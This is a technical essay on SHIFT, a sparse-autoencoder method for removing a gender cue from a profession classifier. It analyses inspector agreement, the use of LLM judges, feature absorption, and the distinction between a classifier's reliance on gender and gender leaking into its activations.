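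Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, used SCR with ten features ablated to check whether ablations keep their causal effect after pruning. Averaged over the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.284 before pruning. Removing the smallest half of the weights cut it to 0.182. Two methods that also consider the activations each weight acts on kept it at 0.250 and 0.230. The drop to 0.182 is far larger than the noise Chanin measured. The gap between the two better methods is smaller than his threshold for single runs, though averaging over 26 layers should reduce the noise. On Mistral-7B, one pruning method raised the score from 0.363 to 0.381, though this average covers only three layers.

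Gupte and colleagues interpret a stable score as a sign that the same ablation still has the same effect. But the standard procedure trains new probes and selects features again for every model it tests, so a pruned model could keep its score with a different set of ten features. A feature list made for the original model would then no longer work.

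## Judging whether a feature is relevant to the task

SHIFT gets its only new information from a person who reads features and decides which ones matter. The automatic score replaces that person with a language model or with labels for the cue, so it can't show how reliable a person's decisions are. Each decision depends on the answers to three questions:

- Can anyone describe the feature, by giving a short account of the text that activates it and the words it promotes?
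- Is the description true, so that the feature is active where the description predicts and off elsewhere?
- Is the feature relevant to the task?

A clear description of a feature can be wrong. For example, "words about women" is false if the feature is off for half of those words. A feature that nobody can describe may still carry useful evidence about a person's profession. Most published measurements concern whether people can describe a feature clearly. Marks and colleagues did not measure how well people agree on whether a feature is relevant to the task.

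### Four features to judge

The feature for female-related words, which promotes "husband" and "née", is easy to judge. Marks and colleagues ablated it because it "probably" contributes to the classifier's use of gender. The feature might instead track married women, or the family details that close many biographies, but neither helps to tell a nurse from a professor, so ablating it would still be right.

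The feature for "RN" and "nurse", which they kept, is easier to judge because it is clearly relevant, but it may also carry some gender information. If most nurses in the dictionary's training text were women, the feature could be more active for female nurses than for male ones. An inspector could easily miss this, because the excerpts that activate the feature most would all be about nursing either way. Comparing its average activation on male and female nurses would reveal the difference, but that requires gender labels, which SHIFT doesn't use.

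A feature that is active on both care work and women is even harder to judge. Suppose its strength is 1 for care work plus 1 for a woman, and a separate nursing feature has strength 1 for every nurse. As in the toy case of two signals, training on the ambiguous set gives each feature a weight proportional to how much its strength differs between male professors and female nurses. That difference is 2 for the mixed feature and 1 for the nursing feature, so the score is 2 × mixed + nursing, and the boundary is halfway between the two groups' scores. The last column shows what happens if the mixed feature responds 1.5 times as strongly to women as to care work.

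| Biography | Score, equal response | Score, stronger response to women |
|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 0 | 0 |
| Female nurse | 5 | 7.25 |
| Male nurse | 3 | 3.5 |
| Female professor | 2 | 3.75 |
| Boundary | 2.5 | 3.625 |

With an equal response, the classifier gets all four groups right and keeping the mixed feature does no harm. With the stronger response to women, it gets every male nurse and every female professor wrong. The inspector would have trouble telling the two cases apart, because in both the strongest excerpts are about women who do care work. Ablating the mixed feature is the safer choice here, since the nursing feature alone is enough to identify profession. If the dictionary had no separate nursing feature, ablating the mixed one could remove most of the evidence about profession.

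The fourth kind of feature is relevant to some tasks and spurious for others. When Karvonen and colleagues ablated profession features to improve a gender classifier, the feature for "RN" and "nurse" would have been spurious. Even when the task is to recognise professions, the feature's relevance depends on details that the categories "professor" and "nurse" leave out. A professor of nursing activates the nursing feature strongly, so someone has to decide whether the classifier should go by the person's field or job title. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's label may depend on the task.

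### How people rated the features

Marks and colleagues did ask people about the first question. Each rater saw the tokens on which a feature or neuron was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, and a series of excerpts with the active words shaded. The rater wrote a description and then scored the unit's interpretability and the complexity of its meaning, each from 0 to 100. These are the mean interpretability scores:

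| Units rated | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| 30 with the largest effect on a grammar task | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| 30 with the largest effect on the profession classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The classifier's features scored 19 points above the features for the grammar task, which suggests that the subject matter helped. Features for pronouns, first names and nursing words are among the easiest to recognise. Features for processing hospital images or for sentence grammar would probably score lower, so 81.5 is a poor guide to how readable other classifiers' features are.

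A mean can also hide a minority of features that are hard to judge. If 11 of the 30 features had scored 50 and the rest 100, the mean would still have been 81.7. The hard cases matter most for SHIFT, because the person must decide about each of them.

The raters tend to describe features by topic and overlook grammar, which can change their judgments of relevance. Suppose a feature is active on past-tense verbs and the excerpts happen to come from obituaries. A rater who describes the feature as "death and family" would probably call it irrelevant to profession. But past-tense verbs might help to separate nurses' biographies, which often list former jobs, from professors' biographies, which often describe current research. It is debatable whether verb tense is a legitimate cue here, but a rater who overlooked the grammar would not consider the question.

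Marks and colleagues, not the raters, judged which features were relevant, and they don't report how often two inspectors would agree. The raters' scores are evidence that people find these features readable, but someone may find a feature readable and still describe it wrongly.

### What the inspectors' choices prove

Marks and colleagues rejected 82% of the features in Pythia's circuit and 93% of those in Gemma's as irrelevant to the task. An inspector who rejected every feature without reading any would therefore have agreed with them at the same rates. To show that reading the features matters, one would have to compare SHIFT with this blanket rule.

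They did not report that comparison for the classifier, though they did something similar in their grammar experiments, where ablating only a few items from a circuit eliminated the model's performance. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* doesn't include the comparison either, because neither of its ablations removed the 12 features that the inspectors kept.

The missing experiment is to ablate all 67 features, or all 46, and retrain the probe on the ambiguous set. If the retrained probe did as well as SHIFT, the circuit search would explain the result and the inspection would have added nothing on this task. If it did much worse, keeping the few features that the inspectors chose would have helped. Another control could keep 12 random features from the circuit, to test whether it matters which 12 are kept.

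Inspection will probably matter on other tasks, whatever the result on this one, because the blanket rule of ablating every high-effect feature works only when the cue dominates the classifier. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes that relied mostly on profession, so the features with the largest effects would have been mostly about profession. If profession had been the target, ablating all of them would have removed the intended signal. Deciding whether profession is the cue or the target requires a judgment about the task. A fairer test of the inspector would use a classifier that depends about equally on the cue and the intended label, so that rejecting every feature would be wrong for about half of them.

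A person can also judge relevance without reading any features. For their concept bottleneck baseline, Marks and colleagues listed 20 keywords related to the professions, including "triage", "clinic", "tenure" and "sabbatical". On Gemma, a classifier that could use only a biography's similarity to these words reached 90.2% profession accuracy and 86.7% in the worst group, which beat SHIFT before retraining but not after. On Pythia it did worse than SHIFT at both stages. So a short list of relevant concepts can work fairly well, at least when the task is simple enough for twenty words to cover it.

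The excerpts also help the inspector because they come from general text, which, unlike the ambiguous set, describes many women who are not nurses. This hardly matters for a pronoun feature, since anyone who reads English knows what "she" means. It could matter a good deal for the mixed feature, if the inspector looks beyond the strongest excerpts and finds the feature active in a biography of a female lawyer.

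### A language model in place of the inspector

Karvonen and colleagues gave the inspector's job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, the model received five excerpts that activated it most, drawn from 10,000 random web texts, and the five tokens that the feature promoted most. Four worked examples showed it how to score. The prompt asked for a one-sentence summary of the excerpts, a one-sentence summary of the tokens, a short discussion and then a score from 0 to 4 for each concept on a list, such as gender, nurse and professor:

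| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most of the excerpts and promoted tokens clearly relate to the concept |
| 3 | About half of them directly relate to it |
| 2 | Some excerpts directly relate to it and others distantly |
| 1 | No excerpt directly relates to it, but single tokens may belong to the same general domain |
| 0 | Nothing relates to it, even distantly |

These scores measure how closely a feature relates to a concept, which is not quite the same as its relevance to a classification task. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a feature for radio and television broadcasting gets 4 for "filmmaker" and 0 for everything else. The feature could help separate filmmakers from dentists but would be misleading for separating them from radio journalists. The score would be the same in both cases because the prompt doesn't include which professions the classifier has to tell apart.

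Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude often gave a score of 0 to features that did relate to a concept, so they counted any score of 1 or more as related. Each remaining false negative leads to the ablation of a feature that the classifier could have used. The prompt also told Claude to treat a feature as unrelated to every concept if it could find no coherent description, so features that Claude cannot interpret are ablated too. Marks and colleagues instead kept the start-of-text features that they could not interpret.

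To check the judge, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and compared the ratings. They reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. An invented set of 60 features shows how it works:

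| | Model: related | Model: unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Person: related | 17 | 13 |
| Person: unrelated | 4 | 26 |

The raters agree on 43 of the 60 features, so pₒ is 0.717. The person calls half of the features related and the model calls 35% related, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.217 / 0.5 = 0.43. Most of the disagreement comes from the model missing 13 of the 30 related features.

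Karvonen and colleagues reported 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They considered anything above 0.4 reasonable and judged that both values met their minimum requirement. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate.

These values are probably optimistic. Karvonen and colleagues refined the prompt by looking at the cases among the 60 labelled examples where the ratings differed, and they report the kappa values after these changes. They mention no separate set of features for a final check, so the values may partly reflect a prompt fitted to these examples. The sample is also small. If the labels were evenly split, the margin of error on each kappa would be around 0.2, so the judge may not really have been better at profession than at gender.

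Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose each rater marks only 6 of the 60 features as related to gender, and both mark 3 of the same features. They agree on 54 features, or 90%, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is again 0.44. In *VABench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, three people labelled episodes. On one criterion they were unanimous in 97.41% of episodes, but kappa was only 0.723 because nearly all the labels were positive.

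The same effect would complicate any measurement of agreement on SHIFT's circuits. Two inspectors who each rejected 43 of Gemma's 46 features, chosen at random, would agree on about 88% of all 46. An inspector who rejected every feature without reading it would agree with Marks and colleagues on 93%, with a kappa of 0. A study of relevance should therefore publish the full table of decisions, because neither raw agreement nor kappa is enough alone.

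### How accurate automatic descriptions are

More recent studies have checked language models against people on larger sets of features, though mostly on whether a feature has a clear meaning. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the five tokens that a feature promotes most and asked whether they share one coherent meaning. Its answers showed substantial to nearly perfect agreement, on the Landis and Koch scale, with a classifier that applies three fixed criteria. At each layer the test used 1,000 features that passed the criteria and 1,000 that failed, so no dominant label distorted kappa. But five tokens can share a meaning while the feature is active on quite different text, so the result has little bearing on whether a full description is true.

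*ScopeSAE* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 random features. Both sorted the features into four types by what triggers them and scored each feature's interpretability. GPT-4o used the four types in similar proportions to the people, which *ScopeSAE* takes as a sign of reliability. This is weak evidence, because two raters can each put a quarter of the features in every type and still disagree about most individual features. The feature-by-feature comparison of interpretability scores is more informative, but those scores measure how clear a feature is, not what it means.

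A description is easier to check when someone uses it to make predictions. *C²R* (2026), a study of a new training method for sparse autoencoders, had three annotators do the same task as an automatic pipeline, which describes a feature and then predicts where it will be active. Each annotator made 450 predictions across 30 features from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5-mini matched the human predictions 97.3% of the time, but the scores derived from the human and model judgments had a correlation of only 0.74. This can happen if most predictions are easy, since the judges then agree nearly always and the scores differ only because of the hard cases. Relevance judgments also depend on hard cases, so 0.74 is the more useful number for SHIFT. Both figures measure only agreement, and a person and a model given the same misleading excerpts can make the same mistake.

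Another check is to increase a feature's strength and see how the model's output changes. *Many Are My Names* (2026) did this with features related to an AI assistant's personas, and used a language model to describe the effects. Two people labelled the same 191 outputs for whether a described effect was present, and agreed 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Measured against the first person's labels, the automatic judge found 98% of the effects that were present, and 90% of the effects it reported were correct. *Many Are My Names* treats whether an effect is specific to the feature as a separate question. Specificity matters just as much for SHIFT, because the feature that promotes "husband" may be one of dozens that do, and some of the others may also carry information about the person's work.

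Agreement seems to fall when annotators have to sort features instead of grading them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators assessed interpretations of 40 features, covering both the text that activates a feature and its effect on the output. Their plausibility ratings were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features, with a weighted kappa of 0.841. When they assigned each feature a relation label, they agreed on only 70%, with an unweighted kappa of 0.576. The two kappas are not directly comparable, because the weighted one counts a one-point disagreement a quarter as much as a two-point one, but 12 disagreements in 40 is a lot. SHIFT also sorts features, into those to keep and those to ablate, so the lower figure is probably the better guess for how well two inspectors would agree.

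### Direct evidence on relevance

*Less is Enough* (2026) comes closest to measuring judgments of relevance. It describes a method for generating training data that covers the features a task needs, which requires identifying those features in a model. GPT-4o-mini summarised each feature from the ten excerpts that activated it most, with the option to answer "Cannot Tell", and then checked its own summary in a separate conversation. It rated each feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", using a rubric written by people. Only features rated "No" counted as irrelevant.

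Two graduate-level annotators then checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o-mini had selected for three tasks. A feature counted as relevant or irrelevant only if both annotators gave it that label. Otherwise, it counted as unclear.

| Task | Confirmed relevant | Irrelevant | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Predicting which response people prefer | 85% | 6% | 9% |
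| Following instructions | 86% | 4% | 10% |

The sample size is uncertain because the paper gives 100 features per task in one place and 200 in another. The main limitation is that the annotators saw only features that the model had already called relevant. The results therefore estimate how often the "relevant" label is right, but not how often the model wrongly dismisses relevant features. In SHIFT, people ablate the dismissed features, and Karvonen and colleagues noticed Claude dismissing relevant ones.

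*Less is Enough* also tested how much mistakes matter by adding errors on purpose. Flipping 20% of the relevance labels reduced the overlap with the original list of target features to 67%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The resulting toxicity detector's score on a measure that combines precision and recall fell only from 62.6 to 59.7. Replacing 20% of the feature summaries with summaries of other features lowered the score slightly more, to 58.9.

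SHIFT is likely to tolerate errors too, as the toy case of two signals illustrates. Suppose gender reaches the probe with strength 3, spread equally over ten features, and profession with strength 2, also spread equally over ten. An inspector rejects six of the gender features and, by mistake, two of the profession features. Gender now has strength 1.2 and profession 1.6, so the retrained probe relies on profession. Yet the inspector judged only 14 of the 20 features correctly, for a kappa of 0.40 with the correct decisions, slightly lower than Claude's for gender.

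This means SHIFT may work on similar tasks even if the inspector judges features only moderately well. It also means that the high accuracy of the retrained classifiers is weak evidence that Marks and colleagues judged the features correctly.

### Features that stay off where they should be active

Feature splitting can hide part of a cue from even a careful inspector. When narrow features for "she", "her" and "Mrs" replace a general feature for women, more of them fall below the threshold for inclusion in the circuit, so the inspector never sees them. Yet the narrow features are often easier to describe than the general one, so a dictionary can score higher on interpretability while the inspector sees less of the cue.

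Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stays off for some words it should cover because a more specific feature also represents the general concept for those words. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "midwife" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, g for "female" and m for "midwife". With a separate feature for each direction, both have strength 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature along (g + m)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with strength √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. As long as "midwife" always comes with "female" in the model's representation, the combined feature reconstructs the representation equally well. Training will then favour a dictionary in which the general feature for women is off whenever the word is "midwife".

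An inspector would probably describe the general one of these two features as "words about women" and reject it. The other feature is active on "midwife", so the inspector would describe it that way and keep it as relevant to nursing. Both decisions are sensible, and the description of the midwife feature is true. But that feature adds the whole of g to the activation whenever it is active, so gender still reaches the probe. Ablating this feature would remove the evidence of care work along with the gender signal.

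The excerpts that SHIFT's inspector reads show where a feature is most active, not where it is unexpectedly off. To find such gaps, the inspector would have to collect words that the description covers and check how strongly the feature activates on each. This is easy with a list of female words, but it requires a guess about the cue, which SHIFT's inspector is supposed to do without. A prediction test like the one in *C²R* can reveal absorption only if it includes words on which the feature is unexpectedly off. Random texts rarely contain "midwife", so a description that fails on that word can still score well.

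Developers are trying to reduce both problems when they train the dictionary. *C²R* adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples, and Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries. Marks and colleagues used older dictionaries and did not test them for absorption, so it is unknown how many of the 12 features they kept for Pythia, or the three for Gemma, also carry gender.

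## What remains of gender after the ablation

After SHIFT and retraining, the profession classifiers' predictions match the gender labels at about chance level. This is good evidence that the predictions no longer follow gender, but the activations may still contain gender information. Reliance is a classifier's use of an attribute, while leakage is how well the attribute can still be recovered from the activations, whether or not any classifier uses it.

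Suppose a model turns each biography into a pair (g, p), where g is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and p is −1 for a professor and +1 for a nurse. The profession classifier gives g a weight of 0 and p a weight of 1. A second classifier, trained on the same pairs with gender labels, gives g a weight of 1 and p a weight of 0.

| Biography | (g, p) | Profession classifier | Gender classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
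| Male professor | (−1, −1) | professor | man |
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | nurse | woman |
| Male nurse | (−1, 1) | nurse | man |
| Female professor | (1, −1) | professor | woman |

Changing g never changes the profession classifier's answer, so its reliance on gender is zero. The gender classifier is always right, so leakage is total. Reliance without leakage is impossible, because if the activations of men and women don't differ, no classifier that reads them can treat men and women differently. A strong enough test that finds no leakage therefore also rules out reliance, but a test that finds no reliance doesn't rule out leakage.

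### What the gender column measures

The gender column compares the profession classifier's answers with the gender labels, without using a classifier trained to predict gender. It supports Marks and colleagues' claim about reliance, that SHIFT "almost completely removes the classifiers' dependence on gender information".

However, the gender score does not always reflect unequal error rates between men and women. Suppose a classifier is right about every woman but misclassifies 20% of the male nurses and 20% of the male professors. The two kinds of error cancel, so its gender score is 50%, the ideal. Its worst-group accuracy, 80%, does reflect the problem.

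Yin and colleagues instead caption the same column as a measure of leakage, but the numbers are inconsistent with that caption. If it were right, the table would show that SHIFT had nearly erased gender from the activations.

The oracle is the clearest evidence that the gender score describes a classifier's answers rather than how well gender can be recovered from the activations. On Pythia, the oracle and the original probe read the same unmodified activations. The original probe is a linear classifier whose answers match gender 87.4% of the time, so a linear classifier can recover gender from those activations with at least that accuracy. The oracle's gender score is 49.4%, which is too low to be a measure of how well gender can be recovered.

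Yin and colleagues also interpret values far below 50% as over-correction. That makes sense for a profession classifier, whose answers could be negatively correlated with gender. A classifier trained to predict gender on balanced data would score far below 50% only by chance, because reversing its answers would then make it better than guessing.

Their own runs on the Gemma models fit the same explanation. The earlier formula for accuracy on biographies where gender and profession agree (profession score plus gender score minus 50) gives 99.1% for their original probe on Gemma-2-2B and 99.0% on Gemma-2-9B. A probe trained only on male professors and female nurses should be almost perfect on those groups, so these values are what we would expect if the column measures agreement with gender. The caption is almost certainly wrong, and the near-50% scores of CircuitLasso, like those of SHIFT,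 are evidence only about the probe's reliance on gender.

### How gender can survive

SHIFT would probably leave some gender information behind even if every step worked as intended. It finds features by their effect on the profession classifier, so the inspector never sees gender features that the classifier ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the effects of ablating features from which a probe reads an attribute, features to which the model's behaviour is sensitive, and random sets of the same size. SHIFT ablates only features that affect behaviour.

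Gender features whose effects are small, or hidden by duplicates, don't reach the inspector either.

Ablation leaves the SAE error term in place, and this term makes up 12% of the variance in Pythia's layer-4 residual stream, where the probe reads. That percentage doesn't limit how much gender information the term can carry, because a signal can be tiny compared with the whole activation and still be easy to read.

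Averaging over tokens makes this more likely. Suppose that, along some direction, the average error term on a token differs by half a standard deviation between men's and women's biographies. The best threshold on a single token would identify gender correctly 60% of the time. Averaging over 72 independent tokens divides the standard deviation by √72, or about 8.5, so the difference grows to 4.2 standard deviations and accuracy rises to 98%. Real tokens aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a difference that is hard to detect on one token can become easy to detect over a whole biography.

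The training objective of Pythia's dictionaries even gives a reason to expect such a trace. Suppose a pronoun adds a signal of true strength a along a feature's direction, and the feature records it with strength f. The part of the loss that depends on f is

(a − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The sparsity penalty therefore makes the feature understate the signal by λ/2. Marks and colleagues used λ = 0.1, so the shortfall is 0.05. In the layer-4 dictionary the strengths on an average token sum to 23 over 61 active features, or about 0.38 each. In this idealised case, ablating a typical feature would leave roughly 12% of its signal in the error term, on exactly the tokens where the feature was active. A pronoun feature would leave behind a weaker copy of the pronoun signal.

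Pythia's dictionary has more than 32,000 directions in 512 dimensions, so many of them must overlap. Ablating a feature subtracts only that feature's contribution. If a retained feature points partly the same way and is more active for women, some gender information remains along the ablated feature's direction.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that combine images and text. An earlier method replaces the embedding coordinates that best predict a sensitive attribute with neutral values. Projecting out a whole subspace, which removes everything along a set of directions, debiased the models more thoroughly. Unlike projection, ablating SAE features spares other information along the same direction, but a short list of features, like a short list of coordinates, may cover only part of an attribute.

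**Features left in place.** Inspectors may keep a feature that carries both gender and evidence of profession, as when absorption makes a feature for "midwife" also represent "female". Nobody judged Gemma's start-of-text features, but this is less worrying than it seems. Gemma processes text from left to right, so activations on the first token can't depend on later words. A feature active only on that token has the same strength for every biography, and after averaging, its value depends only on the length of the text.

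Ordinary words would still carry some information about gender even if ablation removed every pronoun and title. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender about two thirds of the time from scrubbed biographies. Some of the remaining clues are family words, which an inspector would reject. Others, such as a field of research or a type of ward, may be legitimate evidence of profession that also correlates with gender, if men and women choose them at different rates. Keeping those features is right for the task but leaves some gender information in the activations.

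When SHIFT ablates a pronoun feature in layer 2, layers 3 and 4 use the information that remains. If a first name or "husband" still indicates gender, attention can copy that information to other tokens, and an MLP can strengthen it. SHIFT computes the circuit once, on the original classifier, so it can miss features that matter only after others are ablated. Repeating the search on the ablated classifier would expose them, but it would take more computation and leave more features to interpret.

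### What retraining tests

When Marks and colleagues retrained the probe on the ambiguous set, it largely did not go back to using gender. But retraining only tests whether gender or profession is the stronger signal, and doesn't measure how much gender information is left. In the toy case, a profession signal of size 2 and a gender signal of size 1 give the probe a score of 4P + G, up to a constant factor. Profession decides every answer, so the probe's accuracy on gender is exactly 50%, yet a probe trained on gender labels could still predict gender perfectly.

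A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the real probes still used gender. Suppose the score is aP + bG plus standard normal noise, where P and G are each ±1 and encode profession and gender, and the boundary is at zero. Accuracy is then Φ(a + b) when gender and profession agree and Φ(a − b) when they conflict. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The accuracies on the two halves of the balanced set determine the weights a on profession and b on gender.

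| Classifier | Pythia: a | Pythia: b | Pythia: b/a | Gemma: a | Gemma: b | Gemma: b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.88 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.14 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Oracle | 1.48 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

By this estimate, gender went from having more influence than profession to having 10% to 15% as much. The retrained probes still seem to rely on gender slightly more than the oracles do. The model doesn't account for differences between professions, so the second decimal place means little.

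The result also covers only a frozen language model. Fine-tuning the whole model on the ambiguous set could strengthen any faint gender signal in the network, because gender predicts the labels in that set.

### Probes trained after the ablation

Measuring leakage requires training a new classifier to predict gender from the ablated activations and testing it on other biographies. Marks and colleagues did not train one. Reusing a gender probe trained before the ablation isn't enough. If a model stores gender in two coordinates and the ablation removes the one that the old probe uses, the old probe's accuracy falls to chance, but a new probe can use the other coordinate to predict gender correctly every time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether that direction is necessary.

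The same question applies to results that look like successful removal. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a model of recordings from brain cells and ablated features associated with SST interneurons, one type of cell. Accuracy at identifying SST cells fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while accuracy for VIP cells, another type, did not change. This is good evidence that the features are selective, but it is evidence of low leakage only if the drop persists when a new decoder is trained on the ablated activations.

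#### Linear and non-linear probes

The type of new probe also matters, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied networks that learn to suppress a feature during further training. Linear probes for the suppressed feature performed close to chance, but a classifier made of many decision trees still detected it. Its AUC was about 0.72, compared with 0.931 before the suppression and 0.5 for guessing.

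After suppression, adding noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the pre-suppression activations lowered the AUC to about 0.50. The same noise had barely affected detection before suppression (AUC 0.915), so the remaining signal was real but fragile. These networks suppressed the feature through training rather than SAE ablation, so the numbers don't transfer to SHIFT, but a chance-level linear probe would be equally weak evidence of deletion there.

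Non-linear probes don't always find much more than linear ones. In *Refit the Probe*, a small neural network improved on a linear probe by at most 0.75 percentage points at the main layers. The gap was about 6 points at the first layer of one model, but it closed in deeper layers.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows what a thorough leakage test on the biographies looks like, though its method changes the activations with the help of gender labels and doesn't use a sparse autoencoder. After the erasure, it trained several types of probe from scratch:

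| Probe | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6% | 73.3% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% |
| Always guessing the more common gender | 53.7% | – |

The neural network probe used the five-layer design that had been strongest in an earlier search, and it was trained with three random restarts. The support vector machine was tried with seven settings. This makes it less likely that the low scores came from badly trained probes. The nearest-neighbour probe found the most gender information here but the least of the erased attribute on a sentiment classification dataset, so no single type of probe is a safe test on its own.

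To apply the same test to SHIFT, one would train these probes on the balanced set's layer-4 activations before ablation, after ablation, and after ablating random features. This requires no new data. The probes would probably still predict gender with well over 50% accuracy, since ordinary words still reveal it.

#### Probes in sequence on CLIP

*SEM*, a 2026 method for debiasing CLIP, includes a related test that measures something between reliance and leakage. CLIP maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space. The test used 4,000 captions, made by filling 20 templates, such as "A photo of a {gender} {profession}", with 100 professions and two genders. *SEM* trained a linear probe to predict the profession, then a second probe to predict gender from only the first probe's 100 output scores. A control probe predicted gender directly from the vectors.

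The test used two sizes of CLIP, once with the ordinary vectors and once with sparse autoencoder features. It didn't ablate any features.

| Input | Profession | Gender, read directly | Gender, read from profession scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, ordinary vectors | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| Smaller CLIP, SAE features | 99.5% | 99.7% | 80.0% |
| Larger CLIP, ordinary vectors | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.2% |
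| Larger CLIP, SAE features | 99.3% | 99.6% | 74.8% |

Every combination of profession and gender was equally common, and the profession probes were right at least 99.3% of the time, so gender can hardly have affected their answers. But their scores still contained information about gender. For example, the score for "nurse" might be slightly higher for a female nurse than for a male one, while being the highest of the 100 for both. The scores for the other 99 professions could also shift, and a second probe can combine these small differences to predict gender.

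The sparse features reduced this kind of leakage by 12.3 points on the smaller model and 10.4 on the larger one, which supports the idea that a dictionary helps a classifier keep profession separate from gender. But gender remained almost perfectly readable from the features. This makes sense because a dictionary that reconstructs the vectors well has to represent gender somewhere. The direct test is also very easy because the captions contain a word that states gender.

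A classifier that chooses between two professions has only one output score. A gender probe on that score would show whether SHIFT's classifier is more confident about female nurses than male ones. The gender column does not capture this form of reliance on gender when the predicted profession stays the same.

#### The precedent of word embeddings

This problem appeared earlier in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. A common remedy was to find a gender direction, for example from the difference between "he" and "she", and remove it from words that should be neutral. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this hid gender bias without removing it. Words that had been biased towards the same gender were still close to each other afterwards, and a classifier could still predict the direction of a word's original bias. Removing one direction from the vectors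 left their relations to thousands of other words, which still reflected the old associations.

SHIFT may remove more gender information than a method that removes one direction, because it removes many features and its inspectors look for anything irrelevant to the task. In both cases, though, a score tied to what the method changed improves greatly, and that score can't detect gender stored elsewhere. Gonen and Goldberg were testing vectors meant for general use, whereas SHIFT's classifier has one task, so its accuracy on that task is direct evidence of whether the method worked.

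### When leakage matters

Leakage affects a frozen profession classifier's answers only in ways that reliance already measures. A recruiting site that uses only those answers should check the classifier's accuracy for men and for women on biographies like those it will process, and a gender probe would add little. Some applications keep gender recognition on purpose.

Low leakage doesn't guarantee equal treatment within each profession, either. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tested LEACE, an erasure method that makes an attribute unreadable to any linear classifier, on all 28 professions in the biographies. It measured the gap between the shares of a profession's men and women that the classifier recognises. Erasure reduced this gap only from 14.20 to 12.12 percentage points. When the classifier was retrained, the gap was 13.13 points with erasure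 and 14.24 without. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average vectors of all men and all women, but the averages for male and female surgeons can still differ.

Leakage matters more when someone will train on the activations again. In the toy case, profession had strength 2 and gender strength 1, so the probe followed profession. If new biographies are shorter and mention less about work, the strength of profession might fall to 0.8. A probe trained on an ambiguous set of those biographies would have the score 0.64P + G and would follow gender whenever the two conflict. An ablation that passed the retraining test on one dataset can therefore fail it on another.

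The remaining gender information also matters when other people receive the activations. A company that shares vectors of job applicants after ablating gender features cannot control which classifiers the recipients train. Anyone with a few gender labels could try to recover gender with whatever probe works best, so a low gender score for the company's own classifier would be no protection.

The appropriate probe depends on what will use the activations. SHIFT's final classifier is linear, so a linear gender probe at that layer covers what a retrained version could pick up. Where features are ablated in earlier layers, a linear probe can miss gender information that the non-linear attention and MLP blocks above can make linearly decodable.

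*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that erasing a few dimensions can make an attribute much harder to recover, but that strong erasure often means neutralising a large part of the space, which can make the activations less useful for other tasks. Some leakage is unavoidable when profession and gender are correlated. In the ambiguous set, every nurse is a woman, so any activations that identify the profession also identify the gender. Only a balanced set can be used to measure how much gender information remains beyond what the profession reveals.

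## Comparison with concept erasure and balanced retraining

SHIFT leaves some gender information in the activations, but it needs no gender labels. Most older methods for handling a spurious cue need such labels or something close to them. A method with more information should do better, so scores are hard to interpret without knowing what each method requires. The table lists what each method needs to produce a profession classifier. Conflicting examples are those in which the cue and the task label disagree, here male nurses and female professors.

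| Method | Task labels | Cue labels | Conflicting examples | Name for the cue | Task keywords | SAE | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced retraining | yes | yes | yes, many | yes | no | no | labelling |
| Last-layer retraining | yes | yes | yes, fewer | yes | no | no | labelling |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | no, but labels for the data source | yes, in varying shares | no | no | no | choosing data sources |
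| Iterative nullspace projection | for the classifier only | yes | yes | yes | no | no | labelling |
| LEACE | for the classifier only | yes | yes | yes | no | no | labelling |
| SPLICE | for the classifier and the erasure | yes | yes | yes | no | no | labelling |
| Concept bottleneck probing | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | writing keywords |
| Word deletion | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | writing a word list |
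| SHIFT | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | reading features |

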